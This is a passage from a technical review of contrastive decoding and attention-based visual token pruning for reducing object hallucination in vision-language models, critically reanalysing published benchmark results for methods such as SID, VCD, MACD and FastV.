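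The detector limits how finely the method can target objects. At the default setting, it found an average of 1.16 objects per frame, so the method often had only one object to mask or leave alone. Switching to a different detector, Grounding DINO, raised accuracy from 0.71 to 0.74.

In another test on EventHallusion, with one sampled answer per question, MACD and ordinary decoding both scored 42 percent. MACD scored higher only when the model combined several sampled answers, with 50 percent against 44. MACD took 36 percent longer per question and raised peak memory from 7.2 to 11.6 gigabytes.

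### The objection to SID

Xiao and Zhou write that SID suppresses low-importance visual tokens, which "can remove useful cues and bias the model toward 'no' or generic answers". Their evidence is that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's recall on EventHallusion was 0.31 with ordinary decoding and 0.18 with SID. The full set of recall figures is more mixed.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | SID | VCD | MACD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
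| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

SID raised recall on four of the six models and lowered it on two. If keep-low pruning inherently biased models toward answering "no", recall should have fallen more consistently. MACD does have higher recall than SID on all six models, which supports the narrower claim that it misses fewer true events on this test.

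EventHallusion also rewards "yes" answers in general. Precision *P*, recall *R* and accuracy *A* together determine the share π of questions whose correct answer is "yes":

$$1-A = \pi\left[(1-R) + R\,\frac{1-P}{P}\right].$$

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B with ordinary decoding, precision is 0.75 and accuracy is 0.44, so π is about 0.71. Almost all the other results give nearly the same value. A model that answered "yes" to every question would have an accuracy of about 0.71. With MACD, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reaches 0.61, and only two of the six models clearly exceed 0.71, Qwen3-VL-2B (0.75) and Qwen2-VL-7B (0.73).

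With ordinary decoding, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "yes" to about 29 percent of the questions, which is far too few. SID lowers this to about 17 percent, so it shifts this model's answers toward "no". Precision is almost unchanged at 0.76 because SID removed correct and incorrect "yes" answers in nearly equal proportion. The test has only 193 questions, and the fall in recall amounts to about 18 answers. Testing the claim about "generic" answers would require an analysis of longer text.

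The results on the Perception Test, a broader test of video understanding, raise a different doubt. The figures are accuracies.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | SID | VCD | MACD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
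| InternVL3-8B | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.46 |

On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SID lowers accuracy from 0.63 to 0.35, and VCD lowers it to 0.34. The test's multiple-choice questions have three options, so both results are close to guessing. VCD prunes no tokens, so pruning can't be the general explanation for losses this large. On MVBench, another video test, SID improved three models and harmed three, while MACD had the highest accuracy on all six.

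### Doubts about the SID runs

Contrast strength may explain part of SID's low recall. Huo and colleagues use α = 1 and, following VCD, β = 0.1. For EventHallusion, Xiao and Zhou report a best setting of α = 2.6 and β = 0.0036. They say they ran the same search over α and β for VCD, SID and MACD, but they list only one best pair per benchmark, so the α of the SID runs is unknown.

The difference could be large. Suppose the full branch favors "yes" by a margin of 1.0 and the reference branch favors it by 1.5. With α = 1, the final margin is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the answer remains "yes". With α = 2.6, it is 1.0 − 1.3 = −0.3, and the answer becomes "no". The lower β also weakens the constraint, which then excludes "no" only when "yes" is about 278 times as probable, instead of ten times.

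The Perception Test scores are also hard to reconcile with a successful search for good SID and VCD settings. At β = 1, only the most probable word passes the constraint, so any contrastive method gives the same answer as greedy decoding. Xiao and Zhou report that MACD scored 0.61 on this test at β = 1 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, close to the 0.63 for ordinary decoding. If the search for SID and VCD covered the same values of β, it should have found a setting that scored about 0.6 for each method, rather than 0.35. Xiao and Zhou also report a score of 0.62 at β = 1.2, although no word can be 1.2 times as probable as the most probable word. The software may therefore apply the constraint differently from the published formula.

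The original SID method keeps the low-scored tokens in the reference branch and drops the others. Xiao and Zhou explain it the other way round. Elsewhere in the same paper they describe SID as "selecting low-importance visual tokens" and perturbing them, which could mean either version, so it is unclear from the paper which one they ran. A reversed version would keep the strongest evidence in the reference branch and subtract it. When Huo and colleagues tested token selection, a reference branch of this kind made accuracy on adversarial POPE worse than using no reference branch. Reversing the selection could explain the recall of 0.18, but it fits poorly with the gains on four other models.

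### Two sound forms of the objection

Xiao and Zhou's objection holds as stated for keep-high pruning, because this pruning removes low-scored evidence, such as the small cup in the earlier example, from the pass that produces the answer.

The argument is different for SID, because its full branch keeps all the visual tokens. SID's reference branch causes a problem only if low-scored tokens sometimes hold evidence. That evidence then remains in that branch, supports the correct answer there, and becomes part of what SID subtracts. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect such cases in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*. They point out that attention is only a correlational sign of influence, and that more attention to the image does not necessarily mean a larger effect on the output.

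A simplified model shows how much SID could lose. Let the margin in favor of the correct answer be a sum of three parts: *h* from the high-scored tokens, *l* from the low-scored tokens, and *b* from everything else, such as language habits and the general scene. The full branch has the margin *b* + *h* + *l*. The reference branch has *b* + *kl*, where *k* allows for a change in the weight of the remaining tokens. The contrastive rule then gives

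$$m_{\mathrm{cd}} = b + (1+\alpha)\,h + (1+\alpha-\alpha k)\,l.$$

If *k* = 1, the low-scored evidence counts once and the high-scored evidence counts 1 + α times. The answer loses no evidence, but conflicting evidence from high-scored tokens can more easily outweigh the low-scored evidence.

In practice *k* is probably greater than 1. Attention weights sum to one, so removing some tokens increases the weight of those that remain. In the earlier broccoli and carrot example, SID removed tokens with 26 percent of the attention at the first step, which multiplies the other weights by 1/0.74, or about 1.35. With α = 1, the low-scored evidence then counts 0.65 times as much as in ordinary decoding. With α = 2.6 it counts only 0.09 times as much, and a slightly larger *k* would turn it into evidence against the correct answer. Real networks do not add up evidence this neatly, but the calculation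 shows why the unknown contrast strength matters so much to the objection.

An ideal input mask would remove both *h* and *l* but keep *b*. The result would be *b* + (1 + α)(*h* + *l*), which amplifies all the evidence equally, whatever its attention score. MACD should therefore have its largest advantage over SID on questions about small or inconspicuous objects. Xiao and Zhou say their method is especially effective for small and partly hidden objects, but they break down their results by question type and length, not object size, and leave SID out of that comparison.

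## The case that neither counterfactual isolates visual evidence

The cases for pruning and for masking both assume that subtracting the reference branch acts specifically on hallucinated words. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argued from model outputs that the gains on POPE are misleading. In July 2026, Bendre and colleagues examined the network's internals under VCD, SID and Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD), which gives its reference branch a misleading instruction. They assumed that a correction for hallucination must depend on whether the model is hallucinating.

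### Reading the answer at every layer

They ran LLaVA-1.5 on 9,000 POPE questions about COCO images, with greedy decoding and α = 1. To follow the answer as it forms, they used the logit lens, a technique that passes the hidden state of an intermediate layer through the model's own output head, as if the network ended there. At each layer ℓ they computed the margin of "yes" over "no" in both branches, and the shift between the branches:

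$$m_\ell = z_\ell(\text{yes}) - z_\ell(\text{no}), \qquad \Delta_\ell = m_\ell^{\mathrm{full}} - m_\ell^{\mathrm{ref}}.$$

Contrastive decoding adds αΔ to the full branch's margin at the last layer. A method that corrects hallucination should therefore produce a negative Δ when the model wrongly answers "yes" and leave correct "yes" answers unchanged.

The model gave 3,453 true "yes" answers and about 260 false ones. Bendre and colleagues ranked all of them by how far the shift pushes away from "yes", and summarised the ranking by its AUC, the probability that the shift pushes a randomly chosen false "yes" further from "yes" than a randomly chosen true one. An AUC of 0.5 means the shift has no relation to hallucination, and 1 means it separates false answers from true ones perfectly.

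They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the hidden state whether the object is in the picture. By layer 8 of 32 the probe reached an AUC of 0.958, so the information that a selective correction needs is present early.

### A weak signal in SID, none in image noise

At the output layer, the shifts had these properties:

| Method | AUC (95 percent interval) | Mean shift on false "yes" | Mean shift on true "yes" | False "yes" answers pushed further toward "yes" |
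|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 (0.49–0.55) | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 (0.60–0.67) | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 (0.66–0.72) | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD shows a clear null result. SID's interval lies well above 0.5, which indicates a relationship, but Bendre and colleagues call it too weak to be useful because hallucination status explains less than 3 percent of the variance in SID's shift at every layer.

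That percentage is low partly because false answers are rare, 261 out of 3,714. If the shifts in each group follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.691 corresponds to about 3 percent of the variance with the actual group sizes and about 11 percent with equal groups. Even an AUC of 0.889 would correspond to only about 16 percent with the actual group sizes. The AUC is a better measure of SID's selectivity, and at 0.691 the signal is weak.

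The direction of the shift is a more serious problem. SID increases the confidence of the average false "yes" by 1.61. It increases the confidence of the average true "yes" by more, which widens the gap between them, but this doesn't correct any answers unless the threshold for answering "yes" also rises.

Differences in confidence could also explain SID's AUC. Suppose the reference branch has 40 percent of the full branch's margin on every question. A hesitant "yes" with a margin of 1 then shifts by 0.6, and a confident "yes" with a margin of 5 shifts by 3. If true answers tend to be more confident, they shift more, and the AUC rises above 0.5 even though no answer can change. Comparing true and false answers that start with equal margins would show how much of the 0.691 AUC remains.

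Bendre and colleagues attribute the weak selectivity to evidence that remains in the reference branch. A probe on that branch still detects the object with an AUC of 0.940 for ICD, 0.799 for SID and 0.777 for VCD. Evidence that both branches share cancels in the subtraction. This explanation is convincing for ICD, which leaves the image intact. For SID and VCD, the probe does much worse than on the full branch, so the cancellation should be incomplete. A probe can also detect information that the model may not use in its answer. When Huo and colleagues left LLaVA-1.5 with only the low-scored tokens, its accuracy on yes/no questions was close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

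The readings from the middle layers deserve less weight than those from the last one. With VCD, the mean shift on false answers is near zero up to layer 12, climbs to 17.9 at layer 19 and falls back to 3.3 at the output. Bendre and colleagues point out that the shift peaks after the answer has formed, but concede that this alone is not decisive, because later layers carry forward what earlier ones add. Their check of the logit lens also covers only the output layer, where its sign matches the model's actual answer on nearly all 9,000 questions.

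### Could the test have missed a real effect?

An AUC near 0.5 could also mean that the test is too insensitive to detect an effect. To rule this out, Bendre and colleagues introduced an artificial effect of known size. For each question, a probe estimates the probability *p* that the object is present. The artificial shift is −(1 − *p*), which pushes against "yes" most strongly when the object is probably absent. On its own, this shift reached an AUC of 0.885 to 0.889, which is the highest the test can reach in practice.

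They then added a small selective shift to each method's real shift and increased it until the AUC exceeded the top of that method's confidence interval. This required an added shift of 0.15 for VCD, 0.02 for ICD and 0.17 for SID, in the same units as the margins. Each method's average shift is between 9 and 24 times larger than the added shift, so the test would have detected a modest selective component in VCD. For SID, the control shows that the test is sensitive, so the 0.691 is harder to dismiss as noise.

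Another control tests whether the method needs a separate shift for each question. It replaces the shift with a single number, the same for all 9,000 questions, and measures accuracy in percent.

| Method | Greedy decoding | With the contrast | With the contrast's own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 85.49 | 85.04 | 86.48 |
| ICD | 85.47 | 85.04 | 84.93 |
| SID | 85.47 | 85.89 | 86.43 |

For VCD and SID, the average works better than the real shifts. The best constant found, about +0.85, reached nearly 86.9 percent without using any information about the image.

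A constant push toward "yes" helps here because 1,047 of the model's 1,308 wrong answers are a "no" to an object that is present. The selectivity test leaves these errors out. The control still counts against SID, since a method that uses the image should beat its own average shift. But Bendre and colleagues tuned the constant only for the full branch. If SID's individual shifts carry some information, SID plus its own tuned constant might beat the best constant alone.

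### Three controls for captions

Contrastive captions usually come from sampling, where the contrast and the plausibility constraint act together. Bendre and colleagues separated their effects with three controls:

- Greedy decoding has no contrast and no randomness.
- Constraint-only sampling drops the words that the full branch finds implausible, then samples from the rest without subtracting anything.
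- The noise control keeps the constraint but replaces the contrast with random numbers. Their mean and spread match those of the real adjustments.

The table gives sentence-level CHAIR scores for 500 COCO images, with β = 0.1 for the constraint.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
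| Constraint-only sampling | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

On Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, the constraint alone does much better than the constraint with either contrast, so adding a contrast undoes most of the constraint's benefit. On LLaVA-1.5, SID scores 1.6 points lower than the constraint alone. With 500 captions, a share near 50 percent has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so this difference could be chance. Greedy decoding beats every contrastive run. *CONCOR* also reports that turning on the constraint lowers CHAIR for four contrastive methods.

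The noise control covers only LLaVA-1.5. Replacing VCD's contrast with noise lowered the sentence-level score from 57.2 to 51.4 (lower is better), while replacing SID's left it practically unchanged (51.8 and 51.5). Noise this small barely disturbs the sampling, so this control should behave much like constraint-only sampling. The result suggests that VCD's contrast makes captions worse than noise does, and that SID's makes no measurable difference under these conditions.

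Bendre and colleagues attribute the constraint's benefit to its pull toward greedy decoding. They measured the overlap between pairs of answers to 60 questions by dividing the number of distinct word pieces the two answers share by the number that appear in either. On LLaVA-1.5, overlap with greedy answers rises from 0.34 without the constraint to 0.97 at β = 1. At the usual β of 0.1, however, it is only 0.41, and the confidence intervals for 0.34 and 0.41 overlap. They note that constrained answers at this setting are closer to greedy answers than to sampled ones, but so are unconstrained samples. The constraint may help mainly by removing the occasional very unlikely word.

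### What the contrast does to object words

Bendre and colleagues tested whether the contrast singles out invented objects by inspecting the ten highest-scoring candidates at every step of a caption. They kept the words that name a COCO object and checked whether the picture contains it. The table shows the mean amount that the contrast adds to the scores of words for present objects and of words for absent ones.

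| Model | SID, real objects | SID, absent objects | VCD, real objects | VCD, absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | +0.505 | −0.193 | +0.061 | +0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | +0.565 | +0.225 | −0.327 | −0.250 |
| InternVL3 | +1.084 | +0.428 | −0.027 | −0.018 |

The paper counts a method as working when it raises most real objects and lowers most absent ones. Only SID on LLaVA-1.5 clearly does both, raising 58.7 percent of real objects and lowering 61.2 percent of absent ones. The paper concludes that the adjustment carries no signal specific to hallucination.

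This criterion is too strict. Adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves their probabilities unchanged, so only the difference between candidates matters. By this measure, SID favors real objects on all three models, by 0.34 to 0.70, while VCD's differences are all below 0.1 and favor absent objects on two models. *CONCOR*, which compares real and absent objects within the same question, finds that SID's contrast favors the real ones in 74.7 percent of questions on LLaVA-1.5, compared with 41.6 percent for VCD's.

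SID's advantage in these averages doesn't show that it corrects errors. The real and absent objects come from different steps and different images, so they often don't compete with each other. Real objects may also start with higher scores, in which case rescaling alone could produce part of the difference, as with the yes/no margins.

Bendre and colleagues also looked only at the object words that ended up in the captions, and found that every method raises most of those that name objects absent from the image. But they recorded these adjustments while the contrastive method was running. A word that the contrast lowered was less likely to reach the caption, so the words that did reach it were bound to look favored.

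### Gains under greedy decoding

The caption experiments compare contrastive sampling with plain greedy decoding. They don't compare greedy decoding with and without the contrastive subtraction, which would isolate the subtraction's effect. The constraint alone cannot improve greedy decoding, because the most probable word always passes it, so any gain in that comparison would have to come from the subtraction.

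Huo and colleagues had run this comparison before the critique appeared, and SID lowered the sentence-level CHAIR score of all four models. On LLaVA-1.5, SID lowered the score from 49.6 to 44.2, compared with 47.4 for ICD and 46.8 for VCD. The starting score is close to the 50.0 that Bendre and colleagues measured, so an unusually weak baseline can't explain the improvement. SID's average reduction across the four models was 6.2 points, which is hard to attribute to chance.

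The yes/no results agree less well. Bendre and colleagues used greedy decoding for POPE too, and SID gained them only 0.42 points across the three versions, a net 38 questions out of 9,000. Huo and colleagues reported a gain of 4 points on the adversarial version alone. In Bendre and colleagues' run, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered "yes" to 5.7 percent of the questions about absent objects. From the accuracy and F1 that Huo and colleagues report for greedy decoding, the same error rate on the adversarial questions works out to about 29 percent. SID may have had little left to correct in the later run, but a method whose benefit depends so much on the starting model is hard to rely on.

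Contrastive decoding can also beat greedy decoding outside vision. In *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026), a method that contrasts against manipulated audio raised Qwen2.5-Omni's average score on one benchmark from 69.6 to 82.7 percent, with confidence intervals of about 1.5 points on either side. The same method raised the score of another model, DeSTA2.5-Audio, by only 1.1 points and lowered that of a third, Audio Flamingo 3, on a different benchmark. The constraint can't explain a gain of 13 points over greedy decoding, but the gain clearly depends on the model, and these experiments didn't test the pruning of visual tokens.

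### Related findings from other decoding methods

Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Manifold Departure*, repeat the objection that subtraction also penalises language habits that happen to be right. In their tests, VCD lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on all three versions of POPE, including a drop from 80.2 to 78.6 percent on the adversarial version. It lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy on two versions and raised it on the adversarial one.

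They trace the harm to the geometry of the hidden states. Moving a state along VCD's contrast direction takes it away from the region normal decoding occupies, and the distance to its nearest normal neighbours grows with the contrast strength. But contrastive decoding never feeds the shifted state back into the network, so the shift affects later steps only through the word selected. ICD, which subtracts just as uniformly, raised accuracy on all three versions for both models, so uniform subtraction can't be the whole problem.

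*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a defence, though it does not address the July critique. It proposes its own contrastive method, SAFE, which compares each word's log-probability in the normal pass with that in a pass whose visual features are all zero. If the image matters less for invented objects, the gap should be smaller for them. On 100 COCO images, the gap averaged 0.211 for words that the image supports and 0.185 for hallucinated ones, and it separated the two with an AUC of 0.574. On a set of 50 images, the AUC was 0.588.

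This signal is also weak, and it was measured using a reference branch with no picture at all. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low AUC to sparse labels, since only about 1.2 percent of the words count as hallucinated. Rarity by itself doesn't lower an AUC, although missing or wrong labels can. Zhao and colleagues also report that the gap outperforms the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, which had an AUC of 0.380. But reversing the entropy ranking raises its AUC to 0.620. On those 50 images, then, entropy separated hallucinated words from supported ones slightly better than the gap did, and it needs no reference branch.

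SID's caption results also show why CHAIR scores need to be read together with recall. With LLaVA-1.5, SID had a sentence-level CHAIR score of 52.5, against 56.2 for beam search, which tracks several likely continuations and involves no random sampling. But SID's captions were about a tenth shorter than beam search's and mentioned only 65.6 percent of the objects in the pictures, against 76.4 percent. Part of SID's lower score may therefore come from naming fewer objects.

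## Does a low attention score mean a token holds little evidence?

SID and ordinary token pruning are both based on the assumption that visual tokens with low importance scores hold little evidence for the answer. Huo and colleagues tested this assumption on LLaVA-1.5 without any subtraction. They kept only 100 of the model's 576 visual tokens after layer 3, either the highest-scored or the lowest-scored, and evaluated the model on the POPE questions about COCO images.

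### What the model loses with the low-scored tokens

On the random questions, accuracy was 88.8 percent with all the tokens, 85.6 with the 100 highest-scored and 55.3 with the 100 lowest-scored. Accuracy alone hides a shift between two kinds of error. Huo and colleagues don't give recall for this test, but half of POPE's objects are present, so accuracy *A* and the F1 score *F* determine recall *R* and the false-positive rate, the share of absent objects to which the model answers "yes":

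$$R = \frac{F\,(1-A)}{1-F}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = R-(2A-1).$$

With the highest-scored tokens, accuracy (*A*) is 0.856 and F1 (*F*) is 0.839. Recall is 0.839 × 0.144 / 0.161 = 0.75, and the false-positive rate is 0.75 − 0.712 = 0.04. The last two columns of the table are calculated this way from the published accuracy and F1. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Questions | Tokens kept | Accuracy | F1 | Recall | False-positive rate |
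|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | All 576 | 88.8 | 88.6 | 87 | 9 |
| Random | 100 highest | 85.6 | 83.9 | 75 | 4 |
| Random | 100 lowest | 55.3 | 66.1 | 87 | 77 |
| Adversarial | All 576 | 79.3 | 80.9 | 88 | 29 |
| Adversarial | 100 highest | 77.1 | 76.3 | 74 | 20 |
| Adversarial | 100 lowest | 54.0 | 65.3 | 87 | 79 |

Recall is about the same in both versions, as expected, because they differ only in their absent objects. Without the low-scored tokens, the model misses about a quarter of the objects that are present instead of an eighth. It also gives fewer false "yes" answers.

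Lower recall doesn't prove that the model has lost evidence. It may tell present objects from absent ones as well as before and only need more support before it answers "yes". Signal detection theory separates the two effects. It assumes that the model's support for "yes" follows one bell curve for present objects and another for absent ones, and measures the distance between the curves in standard deviations:

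$$d' = z(\text{recall}) - z(\text{false-positive rate}),$$

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. On the random questions, *d*′ is about 2.4 with all the tokens and about 2.4 with the 100 highest-scored. On the adversarial questions it falls from 1.7 to 1.5. If the bell curves are a fair description, the low-scored tokens help a little in rejecting tempting objects and hardly at all in rejecting random ones. Most of the lost recall comes from greater reluctance to answer "yes".

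With only the lowest-scored tokens, the model still answers "yes" for 87 percent of present objects, but also for 77 percent of absent ones. *d*′ is 0.4, and even that may come from the text positions, which received information from every visual token before pruning. Captions show a similar contrast, with an instance-level CHAIR score of 14.4 for all the tokens, 15.2 for the 100 highest-scored and 38.7 for the 100 lowest-scored.

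These results favor the importance score, but the test has no control with 100 randomly chosen tokens. The image encoder mixes information between patches, so almost any 100 tokens might be enough for most POPE questions.

### Attention favors the bottom of the picture

Research on pruning for speed has included that control. The usual baseline is FastV, the keep-high method of Chen and colleagues. It runs all the visual tokens through the first two layers, ranks them by attention, and passes only the top-ranked tokens to the remaining layers. In *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared FastV on LLaVA-1.5 with random selection and with pooling, which averages groups of tokens. They also tested a reversed FastV that keeps the lowest-scoring tokens. The averages in the table cover eight benchmarks and are percentages of the unpruned model's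 performance. The unpruned model scores 85.9 on POPE.

| Selection | POPE, 144 tokens | Average, 144 tokens | POPE, 64 tokens | Average, 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 79.4 | 95.0 | 70.4 | 89.1 |
| Pooling | 81.4 | 96.4 | 71.2 | 87.6 |
| FastV | 71.8 | 89.8 | 58.6 | 78.2 |
| FastV within windows | 80.3 | 93.2 | 72.6 | 87.2 |
| FastV reversed | 59.8 | 70.8 | 45.2 | 61.8 |

FastV performs much worse than random selection. Its scores must carry some information, because reversing the ranking makes the results much worse. The problem seems to be that FastV favors tokens in certain positions. On 8,910 POPE samples, Wen and colleagues found that tokens near the end of the visual sequence had much higher scores and that FastV kept them far more often. The sequence runs from the top of the image to the bottom, so FastV tends to keep the bottom of the image regardless of what it shows.

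To test this explanation, Wen and colleagues divided the token sequence into windows and made FastV choose a fixed number of tokens from each. With 64 tokens, this raised the POPE score by 14 points. But once the tokens have to be spread out, choosing them by attention rather than at random gains only one or two points on POPE and nothing on average.

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models*, measured the size of the bias. They fitted the curve

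$$f(x) = \mu\, e^{\sigma x}$$

to the average attention at each point *x* of the visual sequence, where *x* runs from 0 to 1. For FastV on POPE, σ is 0.96, so the last visual token receives about *e*<sup>0.96</sup> = 2.6 times as much attention as the first. When they fitted the same curve to how often each token survives pruning, σ was 2.73, which makes the last token about 15 times as likely to survive. The ranking amplifies the bias because it has a cutoff, and a moderate rise in the average score lifts many more tokens over it.

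This bias would have the opposite effect in SID, which keeps the lowest-scored tokens in its reference branch. If the scores at layer 3 also rise toward the bottom of the picture, the lowest-scored tenth of the tokens comes disproportionately from the top. The evidence for a clock high on a wall could then stay in the reference branch even when the question is about the clock. In the examples that Huo and colleagues show, the kept tokens move from background to foreground with the question, which suggests that content matters too. But a few examples can't establish how often position outweighs content.

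The direction of the bias depends on the model. In *D2Pruner*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) averaged attention maps over about 1,000 COCO images and found that LLaVA favors the bottom of the image, whereas InternVL and Qwen-VL favor the edges. They suggest that LLaVA's absolute position embeddings are responsible. That explanation is doubtful, because LLaVA's language model also uses rotary embeddings, which encode relative position. FastV's average result on LLaVA fell from 59.6 to 58.4 when Zhao and colleagues left the rotary embeddings out of its scoring.

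A token's score also depends on how the score is defined. *PACT* (Dhouib, Vanier and colleagues, 2025) studied the average attention that a visual token receives from other tokens. If the average runs over every position in the sequence, early tokens score higher because more positions can attend to them. If it runs only over the positions that can attend to the token, late tokens score higher because much of the attention they receive comes from close neighbors. SID's score avoids this problem because it uses only the last text position, which can attend to every visual token. It still has the bottom-of-image bias, which Wen and colleagues found using the same kind of score.

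### Attention weight and actual influence

Even without position bias, an attention score would be an imperfect guide to how much evidence a token holds, because the token's immediate effect depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Its effect on the output also depends on what later layers do with the result.

A token's attention weight can be a poor guide to how much information it holds. Attention sinks, for example, receive a lot of attention but carry no useful information. In *MINT*, Wang, Yang and Zhou (2025) tracked where LLaVA-1.5's attention went as it responded to 500 COCO images. In the first layer, most of it went to the image, and in the second, to the question. From the third layer on, the system prompt received the most, although it was the same for every image. They also found individual heads that attended strongly to the last image tokens, even when those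 were only padding.

LLaVA pads images that are not square. Zhao and colleagues found that the padded areas receive inflated attention scores and that pruning methods often keep them. The choice of fill made little difference to FastV, whose average over three benchmarks was between 62.0 and 62.2 with a mean color, a constant or random values, and 62.3 with a mirror image of the photograph. Excluding the padding from selection raised the average to 64.2. In SID, high-scored padding probably does little harm because the reference branch drops it.

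Averaging over heads can hide evidence that only one specialized head uses. Suppose a layer has 32 heads and only one attends to the small cup from the earlier example. If that head gives the cup's token a weight of 0.2 and the others give it zero, the average is about 0.006. A patch of wall that gets 0.01 from every head would rank higher.

Dhouib and colleagues argue that queries and keys from a single layer can miss tokens that matter in other layers. They instead multiply an attention-like score by the length of the token's hidden-state vector, guessing that a longer vector carries more accumulated information. With this measure, they removed 71.3 percent of the visual tokens from LLaVA-OneVision with a 1.4 percent loss of performance, while FastV could remove only 50 percent at the same loss. Their method also merges similar tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement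 comes from the new measure.

The model can also do without some high-scoring tokens. Zou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Just Chase "Highlighted Tokens" in MLLMs*, found that neighboring patches with similar features often get similar scores, so a high-attention selection contains many near-duplicates. Removing one of them changes little, whereas a low-scoring patch that resembles no other may have no substitute. They also found that the top fifth of the visual tokens receives only about 40 percent of the attention that text pays to the image. The remaining tokens score low individually but together receive about 60 percent.

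### Correcting the score

The usual correction estimates how much attention each position gets regardless of content and divides each token's score by that estimate. Zhao and colleagues use their fitted curve as the estimate, then set the scores of padding tokens to zero. If a token near the top of the image (*x* = 0.1) scores 0.0020 and one near the bottom (*x* = 0.9) scores 0.0030, FastV ranks the bottom one first. With σ = 0.96, and leaving out the constant μ, the corrected scores are 0.0020 / 1.10 = 0.0018 and 0.0030 / 2.37 = 0.0013, so the top token ranks first.

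The correction improved all six pruning methods tested on LLaVA-1.5 with 128 visual tokens kept. FastV's average over ten benchmarks rose from 59.6 to 62.5, close to the unpruned model's 63.1. The other five methods gained between 0.4 and 2.4 points. On POPE, FastV rose from 72.0 to 77.6 with the position correction alone, and to 83.1 with padding also excluded. Gains on the 13-billion-parameter version were smaller, at most one point on average.

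Zhang and colleagues estimate the bias by averaging the attention maps of 1,000 COCO images under the prompt "Please describe the provided image." Zhao and colleagues tried a similar average and found it too noisy. It raised FastV's average score only from 59.6 to 59.8, while the smooth curve without the padding correction raised it to 61.7. Dividing by an average over real photographs also removes some true information about where objects usually are, because photographers tend to put their subjects in certain places.

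Even so, D2Pruner scores 82.4 on POPE with 64 tokens on LLaVA-1.5, against 48.0 for FastV in the same comparison. But it also skips tokens that closely resemble ones already chosen, so the corrected score can't account for the whole gain. Both repairs were designed for pruning that keeps high-attention tokens. Applying one to SID's selection would be easy and would show whether position bias is leaving evidence in the reference branch.

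### Does removing low-scored tokens sharpen the model's focus?

Some researchers argue that low-scored tokens are harmful. Attention weights sum to one, so hundreds of useless tokens could draw attention away from the few that matter. As evidence, *PruneHal* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 receive less attention when the model writes a hallucinated object than they do on average over the caption. The link may not be causal, because low visual attention and hallucinations both tend to occur late in a caption.

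Their method, PruneHal, prunes the stored keys and values through which the model reads the image while it writes. On LLaVA-1.5 it works as follows:

1. The model reads the whole image and the prompt normally and produces the first token of its answer.
2. At the second token, each layer keeps the 40 percent of visual tokens that receive the most attention, about 230 of the 576.
3. The software then monitors the average attention per visual token. When it falls below √0.4, or about 63 percent, of its recorded level in at least half of the layers, each layer again keeps the top 40 percent.
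4. After three rounds of pruning, about 37 visual tokens remain and the pruning stops.

With greedy decoding, this lowered the sentence-level CHAIR score from 44.6 to 35.2. When Sun and colleagues kept the least-attended tokens instead, as a control, the instance-level score was 29.6 rather than 12.4 with sampling, and 16.0 rather than 10.4 with beam search. They also show that attention per remaining token rises after pruning, but this is partly arithmetic, since removing the lowest values from a list raises its average.

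Pruning gradually worked better than pruning hard at the start. When Sun and colleagues cut straight to 37 tokens at the second step, the CHAIR score was 37.2, and the score on MM-Vet, a general test of visual ability, fell from 28.3 to 26.2. With PruneHal, the MM-Vet score rose to 29.4. A judge model rated the captions almost as detailed as before (6.73 against 6.76), but Sun and colleagues ran AMBER without its coverage measure, so they could have missed a loss of correctly named objects.

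Huo and colleagues found the opposite effect on captions. Keeping only the 100 highest-scored tokens raised LLaVA-1.5's sentence-level CHAIR score from 49.6 to 52.7. The difference may come from when the tokens are cut. Huo and colleagues cut them at layer 3, so the deeper layers never processed them. PruneHal cuts tokens only after every layer has processed the full image and the prompt, so the text positions retain information from the dropped tokens. Because it prunes this late, PruneHal cannot change a one-word answer and so cannot be tested on POPE.

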